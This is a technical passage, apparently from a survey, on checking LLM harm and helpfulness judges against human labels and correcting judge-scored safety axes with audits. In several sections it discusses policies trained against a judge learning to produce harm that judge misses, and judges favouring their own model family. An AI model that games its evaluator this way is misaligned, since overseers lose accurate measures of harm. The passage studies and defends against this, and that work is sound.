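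Other explanations are possible, because the two scorers judged mostly different prompts. The cost model scored responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, while GPT-4 scored responses to prompts from other safety datasets and only 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. GPT-4 evidently had harder prompts or a stricter standard, since it rated even Alpaca-7B safe 20 percentage points less often than the cost model did. The gap was 39 points for Safe RLHF, 21 for SACPO and 24 for RePO, so a uniformly stricter standard does not easily explain the change in ranking.

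The reversal also did not recur when Peng and colleagues trained the three methods from Llama-3.2-3B. The cost model rated 91% of RePO's responses safe, 77% of Safe RLHF's and 54% of SACPO's. GPT-4 rated 69%, 46% and 25% safe, respectively.

The Safe RLHF policy also shows that unsafe responses can occur despite a low average cost. Its average was −12.50, but the cost model scored more than 9% of its responses above zero.

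Peng and colleagues take GPT-4's results as a sign that RePO did not overfit its training scorers. The results make it unlikely that RePO's whole improvement is an artefact, but they can't show how much of it people would confirm. Measuring that would require human labels for the responses that the cost model scored, from both RePO and SACPO, because SACPO did not train against the cost model.

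## Measuring how well judges agree with people on harm and helpfulness

Human labels could show which scorer was right about Safe RLHF and SACPO, but labelling every response on a plot is expensive. Researchers usually have people label a sample, check how often a judge gives the same answers, and let the judge score the rest. This works only if they choose the right responses for the sample and the right statistic to measure agreement.

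### Agreement, sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Suppose people and a judge each label the same 1,000 responses. People label 50 of them harmful. The judge flags 25 of those and 25 others.

| | People: harmful | People: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Judge: harmless | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Three percentages describe this table:

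- Percent agreement is the share of responses that get the same label from both, here 950 of 1,000, or 95%.
- Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, here 25 of 50, or 50%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless responses that the judge passes, here 925 of 950, or 97.4%.

The judge and the humans agree on 95% of responses, and both label 5% harmful. But the judge misses half of the responses that humans label harmful, and half of its own harmful labels are wrong. A judge that labeled every response harmless would also reach 95% agreement.

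Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Here the judge and the human raters each call 5% of responses harmful, and they agree on 95% of all responses. Two raters who assigned labels at random at that rate would agree 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.5%, of the time, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.47. The judge that flags nothing gets a kappa of zero.

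Kappa depends on the sample as well as the judge. The next table shows kappa for one judge, whose sensitivity and specificity are both 93%, on samples with different amounts of harm.

| Share of responses that are harmful | Agreement | Kappa | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 0.86 | 93% |
| 20% | 93% | 0.80 | 77% |
| 8% | 93% | 0.64 | 54% |
| 2.5% | 93% | 0.37 | 25% |

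A kappa from a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses is a poor guide to how well the judge agrees with people on responses from a policy that is rarely harmful. Sensitivity and specificity transfer better between samples, provided the responses are equally hard to classify. Unlike kappa, they also show whether the judge tends to miss harmful responses or flag harmless ones.

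### Five checks of harm judges

Five studies from 2026 compared their harm judges with people. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues) scores the reasoning and final answers of 15 models against 20 safety principles. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues) tests whether rewording or translating a harmful request changes how models respond. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues) searches for harmful replies in simulated counselling sessions. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues) makes harmful requests more persuasive and translates them into four Indian languages. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav) trains policies with DPO on preference pairs ordered from easy to hard.

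| Study | Sample | Human raters | Agreement | Kappa | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, *Chain of Risk* | 80 reasoning traces and answers, each scored on 20 principles | Three | 86.7% for answers, on exact scores from 1 to 5 | 0.74 for answers, 0.71 for reasoning | – |
| Zhou and colleagues, surface forms | 185 responses, with extra harmful ones | One | – | 0.86 | – |
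| Lee and colleagues, *MHSafeEval* | 100 dialogues, of which 86 to 91 were usable | Two experts | 78% to 87% | 0.33 to 0.39 | Depends on the expert |
| Mondal and colleagues, *IndicSafeEval* | 100 responses in each language | Human annotators | Overall rates compared | – | Judge's harm rate is 4 to 8 points higher |
| Kumar and colleagues, curriculum learning | 200 responses, half of them judged unsafe | Two of the authors | 93.0% | 0.86, calculated from the counts | 13 harmful responses missed, 1 false alarm |

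These figures don't rank the judges, because the samples contain different amounts of harm and the raters answered different questions.

MHSafeEval has the lowest kappas even though its agreement is fairly high. The published precision and recall imply that, of 91 dialogues, one expert, Annotator A, called 82 harmful and the judge called 80 harmful. With rates that high, chance alone would produce 80% agreement, so the observed 87% gives a kappa of only 0.33. A judge that called every dialogue harmful would have agreed with Annotator A more often, 90% of the time.

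The low kappa also reflects a real weakness. The judge flagged five of the nine dialogues that Annotator A considered harmless, and 14 of the 23 that Annotator B considered harmless. These numbers are small, but a judge that flags more than half of harmless dialogues would produce a high harm rate even for a safe counsellor. The judge also missed seven dialogues that Annotator A considered harmful and four that Annotator B did, so it looks slightly too lenient by Annotator A's labels and too strict by Annotator B's.

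In IndicSafeEval, the judge labeled more attacks successful than people did in every language. The rates were 88% for the judge and 80% for people in Bengali, and 54% and 49% in Hindi. Similar rates can come from very different labels, so these small differences don't establish the close agreement that Mondal and colleagues infer from them. In the Hindi sample, the judge and people could have agreed on as many as 95 of the 100 responses or as few as three.

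A second comparison by Zhou and colleagues shows this happening with two judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o labelled the same 250 responses, and one flagged 21 as unsafe while the other flagged 19. They agreed on 95.2% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.67. These figures imply that both judges flagged the same 14 responses, and only one judge flagged each of another 12. A plot showing only the overall harm rate would hide this disagreement, which covers nearly half of the responses that either judge flagged.

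Claude's kappa may be higher against the human annotator (0.86) than against GPT-4o because the human sample had extra harmful responses. In the earlier table, the same judge's kappa drops from 0.86 to 0.64 when harm falls from 50% to 8%. Zhou and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed text. Each group had only 55 to 75 responses, so a modest difference between languages could be due to chance.

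In Chain of Risk, Li and colleagues count a response as highly harmful if its score reaches 4 on any of the 20 principles, but their kappa measures agreement on one principle at a time. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless scores and these errors were independent, 18% of harmless responses would have at least one false flag. Real errors probably cluster in the same responses, which would lower the figure. To validate a harm rate, researchers need to compare judge and human labels for whole responses.

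### When missed harm is not a mild bias

Kumar and colleagues found that 13 of the judge's 14 errors were harmful responses it had labelled safe. They conclude that their harm rates are "mild under-estimates" and that the bias makes their method's improvement look smaller than it is. Both conclusions depend on how they chose the sample.

Two of the authors labelled a sample of 200 responses, 100 that the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had labelled unsafe and 100 that it had labelled safe. They did not see the judge's labels or which policy wrote each response. They agreed with 99 of the unsafe labels and 87 of the safe ones. Within the sample, the judge identified 99 of the 112 responses they labelled unsafe, a sensitivity of 88%.

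That sensitivity doesn't apply to the full results, because the judge labelled most of the trained policies' responses safe. In the sample, 13% of the responses judged safe were harmful (95% interval 8% to 21%). At that rate, if the judge labels nine tenths of a policy's responses safe, it misses harm in about 12% of all the policy's responses.

Averaged over three models and three sets of harmful requests, the judge called 23.5% of responses harmful after standard DPO and 9.9% after the new method, Staged-Competence. If the sample's error rates hold for both, the true harm rates are

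standard DPO: 0.235 × 0.99 + 0.765 × 0.13 = 33.2%

Staged-Competence: 0.099 × 0.99 + 0.901 × 0.13 = 21.5%

The judge detects only 46% of the new method's harmful responses. The method's harm rate more than doubles, and its improvement over standard DPO falls from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

The argument that the improvement is understated rests on another assumption, that the judge misses the same share of each policy's harmful responses. If the judge catches 70% of them for both policies, the harm rates are 33.2% and 14.0%, and the improvement grows to 19.2 points. Staged-Competence is safer under either assumption, but its position on a harmlessness axis differs considerably between the two.

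We would need to know the judge's errors for each policy to decide between the assumptions. The sample mixes responses from both trained policies with responses from models that had their safety training removed, and Kumar and colleagues don't say which models wrote the 13 responses the judge missed. If most came from the models without safety training, both trained policies would need a smaller correction.

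The judge may catch a smaller share of the harmful responses from the safer policy, for two reasons. Training may remove the most obvious harm first, leaving responses that are harder to classify. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also filtered the training data, keeping only pairs in which it classified the chosen response as safe and the rejected one as unsafe. Both trained policies could therefore have learned to produce the kinds of harmful responses it misses.

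On the same 200 responses, newer judges also did not always agree with people more often. GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels most often, at 93.0%, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at 91.0%, Llama Guard 2 at 84.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 82.0%. The gap between the top two is only four responses. GPT-4o-mini's 11-point lead over Claude Sonnet 5 is harder to explain by chance, though the two models may have applied the rubric differently.

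### How judges differ by criterion and type of harm

A judge validated on violent requests may not be reliable on financial advice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same responses from GPT-4o-mini. Of these, 300 gave advice in regulated fields or made decisions about people, such as whom to hire. Another 56 answered requests about violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects. The judges answered yes-or-no questions about each response, including whether it was safe and whether it was helpful.

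The table gives the results for English. Overlap is the percentage of matching labels, and Krippendorff's alpha is an agreement measure related to kappa that can handle more than two raters.

| Question | Advice and decisions: overlap | Advice and decisions: alpha | Violence and crime: overlap | Violence and crime: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
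| Is the response safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |

The judges' helpfulness labels overlap almost equally in the two sets, but alpha is 0.19 for the advice set and 0.78 for the other. The judges gave nearly all the advice the same helpfulness label, so most of their agreement on it could have arisen by chance. They agreed on the safety of advice slightly less than chance would predict.

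Much of that disagreement comes from different definitions of safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. The other judges were much more lenient. Changing the judge could therefore almost reverse a harmlessness axis for a financial assistant, and a vote among judges would only hide the disagreement. Researchers need to decide whether such advice counts as harmful, then write that decision into the instructions for both people and judges.

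Judges can also miss what a response leaves out. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found that it often failed to flag missing warnings. In one case, it labelled a Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning, but labelled the English original safe even though that lacked one too. A validation sample should include responses that are harmful because of what they omit, such as medical advice that doesn't mention a dangerous drug interaction.

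None of these comparisons used human labels. They show that the judges can't all be right, without showing which one is closest to people.

### Helpfulness needs its own validation

A judge that works well on one axis may be unreliable on the other. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated each response into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdict stayed the same. The table shows alpha across the six language versions of the responses about violence and crime.

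| Judge | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Command-A | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Command-A's helpfulness verdicts rarely changed with the language, but it was the least consistent judge of safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent judge of helpfulness and did much better on safety. A consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate, since it can repeat the same mistake in six languages, and a poor translation may deserve a different verdict. Still, consistency on helpfulness doesn't make up for safety labels that change with the language.

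Style affects helpfulness verdicts too. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each piece of advice in ten ways, keeping the facts and the overall assessment but changing features such as tone, length and order. Gemini 2.5 Flash's helpfulness verdicts matched across versions only 76% of the time. The other judges' verdicts matched 88% to 97% of the time, but their alpha was between 0.10 and 0.58. Some rewrites expressed more or less confidence, which could reasonably change how helpful the advice is, so style alone may not explain every change in verdict. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which apologetic or verbose phrasing changed judges' safety verdicts.

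On a helpfulness axis, the direction of a judge's errors matters more than their number. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of responses from two policies and prefer each policy half the time. One policy always writes the longer response. A judge disagrees with people on 200 pairs, so agreement is 80%. If 100 of its errors favour each policy, the win rate stays at 50%. If 175 favour the longer response and 25 the shorter one, the policy with longer responses wins 65% of the comparisons. Validation of a helpfulness judge should therefore count errors that favour the longer response separately from errors that favour the shorter one.

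Noise in the human labels also limits the agreement a judge can reach. Given how often Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with each other on helpfulness, a perfect judge would match a single worker only about 81% of the time, so a judge that matches 78% of the time may be doing very well.

### Self-preference

A judge shows self-preference if it favours responses from its own model or a related one. This can affect either axis when a plot compares policies from several developers. Zhou and colleagues reduced the risk by choosing a judge from Anthropic, which made none of the five models they tested.

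In MHSafeEval, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether AI counsellors' replies were harmful, then repeated the judgments with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The two judges agreed on 60% of the replies from GPT-3.5 and 62% of those from Gemini 2.5. Lee and colleagues argue that self-preference would have produced higher agreement for OpenAI's models, so they find no sign of it.

The test can't rule out self-preference, because the bias could lower agreement as easily as raise it. If GPT-4o-mini rated GPT-3.5's harmful replies as safe and Gemini didn't, the two judges would disagree more often about those replies. A better test compares harm rates. If the OpenAI judge flags 10% of an OpenAI policy's responses and 20% of a Google policy's, while the Google judge does the reverse, each judge is probably favouring its own family. Measuring how far each judge is from people's views still requires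 human labels.

The low agreement is a concern. For five of the eight counsellor models, the judges agreed on 46% to 57% of replies, and for Llama 3.1 they agreed on only 41%. Lee and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, but chance agreement is 50% only if at least one judge calls half the replies harmful. If both judges called 80% of replies harmful, they would agree 68% of the time by chance.

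A study in which all the responses come from one source can't separate a judge's self-preference from general leniency. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the advice and then, as a judge, gave every piece the same safety label in all six languages. It may favour its own writing, or it may rate such advice safe no matter who wrote it.

### How rubrics score refusals

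Judges and people can disagree because they were told to treat refusals differently. Suppose three policies each respond to 100 harmful requests. A bare refusal only declines, while a safe answer offers useful information that doesn't assist the harm.

| Policy | Bare refusals | Safe answers | Harmful answers | Score if every refusal is safe | Score if bare refusals get no credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
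| A | 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 0% |
| B | 40 | 50 | 10 | 90% | 50% |
| C | 0 | 80 | 20 | 80% | 80% |

If every refusal counts as safe, A and B are equally harmless and C is the worst. If bare refusals get no credit, C ranks first, even though it gives twice as many harmful answers as the others. A rubric that gives no credit for bare refusals rewards helpfulness as well as safety, so it is a poor choice for an axis labelled "harmlessness".

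Some evaluations treat every response that isn't a refusal as harmful. Zhou and colleagues instead ask separately whether a response refuses and whether it gives practical help with the harmful request. When they changed English requests into a mixture of English and Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals fell from 71.4% to 63.2%, but its practical help with harm also fell, from 14.9% to 6.5%. Judged by refusals alone, the model would seem less safe on the mixed-language requests, even though it gave practical help with harm less often. The limit of 256 tokens per response may explain part of the fall in harm, because it could cut off a long answer before the dangerous details.

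In some settings, a bare refusal can be harmful. A counselling assistant that says "I can't discuss that" when someone mentions suicidal thoughts may leave them in danger. Lee and colleagues warn that a refusal in counselling can be a form of avoidance, so they interpret refusal rates together with harm scores.

Gibberish causes a similar problem. Li and colleagues adjusted models' internal activations to make the models safer. In a test on 20 prompts, the adjustment they eventually chose lowered one model's unsafe rate from 80% to 40%. A longer-lasting version lowered it to 15%, but when they read the outputs, they found repetitive or off-topic text. People might also label that text harmless, so even perfect agreement on harm wouldn't reveal the failure. To detect it, the same responses have to be rated for helpfulness.

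Two-axis plots are clearest when harm, refusal and helpfulness are recorded separately for every response. The harmlessness axis can then show the harm rate alone, and unhelpful refusals can lower a policy's helpfulness score. People and judges should receive the same definitions, or some of their disagreement will come from differences between the definitions.

### Choosing the responses and the human standard

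Training can teach a policy to produce errors that a judge misses, so the sample should include responses from every policy on the plot, and the judge's error rate should be measured separately for each. A pooled rate can hide a high error rate on one policy. If a judge agrees with people on 95% of responses from seven policies and 60% from an eighth, its agreement across equal samples from all eight is still 91%.

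Researchers also need fresh responses for the final check, because picking the best version of a judge's prompt inflates its measured agreement, just as picking the best checkpoint inflates its score. Suppose they try ten versions on 50 labelled responses, and each would agree with people 80% of the time in the long run. If the versions' errors are independent, the best one will show about 89% agreement on those 50 responses. Errors from similar prompts usually overlap, which reduces the inflation.

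Existing preference data can't always replace new labels. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the "chosen" response is the safer of two, and both may be harmful. When Kumar and colleagues filtered the data, GPT-4o-mini labelled 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe. Those labels aren't necessarily errors, because a response can be safer than the alternative and still be unsafe.

Human raters disagree too, so a judge's agreement with people needs to be compared with people's agreement with each other. In Chain of Risk, the average kappa for final answers was 0.74 between judges and people and 0.68 between people. For reasoning traces, the figures were 0.71 and 0.62. In MHSafeEval, the published counts imply that the two experts agreed on between 72% and 81% of the dialogues they both labelled. The judge agreed with one expert 80% of the time and with the other 87%, which is about as often as the experts agreed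 with each other, or more often.

A judge can agree with human raters more than they agree with each other and still make mistakes. Suppose half of all responses are harmful and each rater independently gives the right label 90% of the time. Two raters then agree on 82% of responses, for a kappa of 0.64, while a perfect judge has a kappa of 0.80 with each rater. A judge with a kappa of 0.70 is above the raters' agreement with each other but below the perfect judge's score.

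A judge's consistent errors can do more damage than the carelessness of individual raters, because they don't average out over more responses. Before relying on a kappa that matches the human one, researchers should therefore read the judge's errors and check whether they come mostly from one policy, one type of harm or one style of writing.

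## Correcting a model-scored axis with a human audit

A researcher can correct the judge's result on all of a policy's responses by having people label a sample of them and using the differences between those labels and the judge's scores. The sample can be small because it is only needed to measure the judge's errors.

### Correcting a harm rate

The calculation used earlier for cost models gives a judged harm rate from a true one:

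judged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction fails when its denominator is zero, which happens when a test flags true cases and non-cases equally often. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that such a test provides no information about the true rate.

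Suppose a judge labels 10% of policy A's responses harmful and 8% of policy B's, and the developer trained B against this judge.

| Policy | Judged rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 8.0% |
| B, if the judge works as well as on A | 8% | 0.90 | 0.97 | 5.7% |
| B, if it has learned to evade the judge | 8% | 0.40 | 0.97 | 13.5% |

B is safer than A if the judge works equally well on both, but more harmful if the judge's sensitivity on B is below about 65%. Judging more responses would not show which is the case. With 10,000 responses from each policy, B would look safer on the raw rates by about five standard errors, even if it were more harmful.

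Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns researchers never to run significance tests on raw judge scores. In his simulations, high agreement with people did not prevent false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical ratings, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

### Why each policy needs its own audit

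Auditing one policy and applying its error rates to all the others cannot change the order of the policies, because a correction with fixed error rates only shifts and stretches the harm axis. Every policy on the front therefore stays there.

Correcting different models' scores with the same error rates can also enlarge an error in their comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using an answer key in place of human labels. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen when Mistral Large was the judge. Correcting both models with shared error rates increased this false deficit to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3).

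Correcting with separate error rates gave a difference of almost zero, but the interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the denominator in the correction was close to zero.

On mathematics questions, the two models' true accuracies were 0.3 points apart, and the judge's quality did not differ detectably between them. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Failing to find a difference in the judge's errors is therefore not enough to justify using the same correction for both models.

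Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue for reusing error rates in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If the judge's verdict depends only on whether a response is truly right, its sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the share of right responses changes. They acknowledge that length, style or prompt type could break this assumption. Training against the judge is especially likely to break it.

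### How uncertain sensitivity widens the interval

An audit only estimates the judge's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [J(1 − J)/n + (1 − T)² × spec(1 − spec)/m_safe + T² × sens(1 − sens)/m_harm] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here J is the judged rate, T is the true rate and n is the number of judged responses. Of the audited responses, people labelled m_safe as safe and m_harm as harmful.

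Suppose B's sensitivity is 40%. A random audit of 400 responses will contain about 54 harmful ones, which gives a 95% interval for sensitivity of roughly 27% to 53%. That uncertainty alone puts B's harm rate anywhere from 10% to 21%. An audit of 100 responses will contain only 13 or 14 harmful ones, which widens the sensitivity interval to 14% to 66% and the harm rate range to 8% to 46%. With the smaller audit, we can't rule out that B is as safe as A.

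Specificity matters most when the judged rate is low. If the judge flags 2% of a policy's responses and its specificity is supposedly 97%, the corrected rate is −1.1%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, report that the correction often gives negative rates and criticize it for treating the error rates as known. Researchers can replace a negative rate with zero, but they should also check whether the specificity was measured on responses that were harder to classify than the policy's.

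Small audits also need a confidence interval suited to small samples. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. Lee, Zeng and colleagues improve it by adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to the counts used to calculate each error rate.

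### Correcting an average score

Helpfulness ratings usually have more than two values, so sensitivity and specificity don't apply. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), corrects the average directly:

corrected mean = mean model score over all responses + mean (human score − model score) over the audit sample

In a random audit, the second term is an unbiased estimate of the model's average error, whatever caused it. The approximate variance is

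Var(model score)/n + Var(human score − model score)/m

where n is the number of model-scored responses and m is the number in the audit. The formula treats the two sets as separate samples, which makes little difference when n is much larger than m.

Suppose a judge gives 10,000 responses an average helpfulness score of 7.4 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5. People rate 400 of these responses, and their scores average 0.6 lower than the judge's. The differences have a standard deviation of 1.0. The corrected mean is 6.8 and its standard error is √(1.5²/10,000 + 1.0²/400), or 0.052, so the 95% interval is about 6.7 to 6.9. If the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.8, matching this precision without the judge would take about 1,190 ratings, about three times as many.

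With enough model-scored responses, the audit saves ratings whenever

Var(human score − model score) < Var(human score)

In the example, this requires a correlation above 0.42 between human and judge scores. At a correlation of 0.3, the corrected mean would be less precise than the average of the 400 human ratings alone.

The same method works for harm rates if harmful counts as 1 and safe as 0. In an audit of 400 of B's responses, people would label about 54 harmful and the judge would flag about 32. Adding the difference of 5.5 percentage points raises the judged rate from 8% to 13.5%. The variance of the per-response difference is roughly the share of responses on which people and the judge disagree, so the correction saves human ratings only if that share is lower than the harm rate.

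This condition is hard to meet when the policy is safe. The cost model in the earlier example is 85.8% accurate, so its labels differ from human labels on 14.2% of Beaver-v3's responses, while only 2.45% of all Beaver-v3's responses are harmful. Estimating Beaver-v3's harm rate by correcting the cost model this way would take about five times as many human ratings as using human ratings alone.

### Giving a weak judge less weight

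A refinement called PPI++ avoids this waste by giving the model's scores a weight, λ:

corrected mean = human mean in the audit + λ × (model mean on the other responses − model mean in the audit)

At λ = 1, this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human ratings. The best λ is close to the covariance between human and model scores divided by the variance of the model scores. With many scored responses, PPI++ reduces the number of ratings needed by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between human and model scores. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the example, ρ² is 0.62 on A's responses but only 0.22 on B's, so training against the judge has also made it much less useful for measuring B.

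The weight also helps when the axis shows reward-model scores, which have a different scale from human ratings. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, go further by using the audit to estimate the expected human score at each model score. In their simulations, a flexible curve gave the narrowest intervals when the relationship between model and human scores wasn't a straight line, though simpler, less precise corrections were still valid.

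The next table gives the half-width, in percentage points, of the 95% interval for A's and B's harm rates. Each policy has 10,000 judged responses, of which 400 were chosen at random and audited.

| Method | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, treating error rates as known | ±0.7 | ±1.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, estimating error rates from the audit | ±2.2 | ±6.5 |
| Human labels in the audit alone | ±2.7 | ±3.4 |
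| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.9 | ±3.2 |
| PPI++ | ±1.7 | ±3.0 |

The interval in the top row is misleadingly narrow because it omits the uncertainty from the audit. Among the valid methods, Rogan-Gladen is by far the least precise for B. It uses the audit to estimate the judge's errors but doesn't use the number of audited responses that were harmful. The 5.5-point difference between A and B would not be statistically significant with Rogan-Gladen, but it would be with the human labels alone.

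Chen and colleagues prove that for large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. They tested the methods on human votes between pairs of chatbots, using 41 to 49 votes as the audit. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the efficient methods, including PPI++. But the audit votes alone would have given intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so these weak judges did not reduce the number of human ratings needed.

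Lee, Zeng and colleagues still prefer Rogan-Gladen because prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the audit and the test set have different shares of correct responses. This is a problem when a researcher reuses old labels, but not when each policy has its own random audit, so PPI++ is usually the better choice for a safety plot.

They also work out when Rogan-Gladen is more precise than using the same ratings for human evaluation alone. Even with unlimited judged responses, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above 85% when half the responses are harmful, 93% when 10% are, and nearly 98% when 2.5% are. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

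### Choosing which responses to audit

A simple random sample is the least risky choice, but most of the responses rated will be obviously safe. A researcher can instead divide the responses into groups, sample some groups more heavily, and weight each group's result by its share of all the responses.

Suppose a second judge flags 12% of B's responses that the training judge passed. The table shows a typical result from an audit of 400 of B's responses that oversamples those suspected of being harmful.

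| Group | Share of responses | Audited | Harmful | Contribution to harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge flags | 8% | 66 | 45 | 5.5 points |
| Only the second judge flags | 12% | 106 | 53 | 6.0 points |
| Both judges pass | 80% | 228 | 6 | 2.1 points |

The raw share of harmful responses is 104 out of 400, or 26%, but the weighted share is 13.6%. Its 95% interval is about ±2.2 points, compared with ±3.0 for PPI++ on a random audit. A standard rule sets each group's sample size in proportion to the group's share of responses multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels.

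Oversampling only the training judge's flags would be a mistake, because most of B's harm is among the responses this judge passes. If people audited 200 flagged and 200 passed responses, the interval would widen to about ±3.7 points. The judge's sensitivity would also look too high, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' sample. Weighting corrects the sensitivity estimate but does not recover the lost precision.

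Auditing only the responses on which the judge is unsure is no better, because a judge can be confidently wrong. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial judge that returns a probability of harm. On a set of human-labelled responses, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses but never confidently flagged a safe one. The safety classifier Llama-Guard-3 also missed 15 of those 30. If the two models' errors were independent, it would have missed about three.

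After policies were trained with Jev's scores as the reward, two annotators labeled 200 responses, sampled according to the verdicts of Jev and another classifier, Qwen3Guard. Other judges, including frontier models, flagged at most one of the 10 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. A human audit therefore needs a separate random sample of the responses that every judge passes.

That sample has to be large enough to contain some misses. If 0.5% of the passed responses are harmful, an audit of 100 has a 61% chance of finding none, and it takes about 600 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. An audit with no disagreements is especially misleading under prediction-powered inference, because the correction and its estimated variance are both zero, which makes the judge look perfect. A better summary is a 95% upper limit on the share of passed responses that are harmful,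 which is about 3/m when an audit of m responses finds none.

Arawjo's software does not calculate statistics from fewer than 15 human labels, but that minimum is far too low to measure rare harm reliably. If 5% of a policy's responses are harmful, a random sample of 15 has a 46% chance of containing none.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes generating responses with a different model, chosen to produce rare harms more often, then weighting them by how likely the original policy was to write them. This reduces the number of responses needed, but a judge still defines harm, so the estimate omits any harmful response that the judge scores as harmless.

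### Assumptions and criticisms

The standard formulas assume that the researcher chose the audit sample without looking at the human labels. If the researcher keeps adding ratings for whichever policy looks worst, the usual intervals may be wrong. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) says that most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation make this assumption, and develops a method for ranking models when earlier results determine the next comparison.

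With few labels, even a valid correction can be too noisy to be useful. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) criticize Rogan-Gladen for relying on separately estimated error rates, and prediction-powered inference for using no information about the judge's reliability. They estimate the harm rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to 75% intervals calculated from the human labels. This adds some bias but reduces noise. The average squared error was up to 9% lower than with other methods that didn't divide the responses into groups. When they grouped responses by the judge's confidence, it was up to 30% lower than with the strongest alternative. For a safety plot, the intervals would have to come from each policy's own audit. Otherwise, they could exclude the low sensitivity that the audit is supposed to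 detect.

Researchers also disagree about how to calculate intervals. Fiedler uses the bootstrap, which recalculates the result on many random resamples of the data, because it can handle complicated comparisons. Arawjo found the bootstrap unreliable for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. An audit of several hundred responses partly avoids this problem, but if only five of them are harmful, the estimate of sensitivity still depends on those five labels.

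All these corrections move the axis towards the judgments of whoever labelled the audit sample. Lee, Zeng and colleagues treat human labels as the truth and leave disagreement between people to future work. If raters overlook 30% of B's harmful responses and make no other mistakes, a perfect correction for the judge's errors still gives B a harm rate of 9.5% instead of the true 13.5%. Raters may also overlook more harm from one policy than from another, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment on misleading answers. An audit's small size makes it easier to hire better raters, since reading 400 responses at three minutes each takes 20 hours per policy.

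## Redrawing and reporting the front under several scorers

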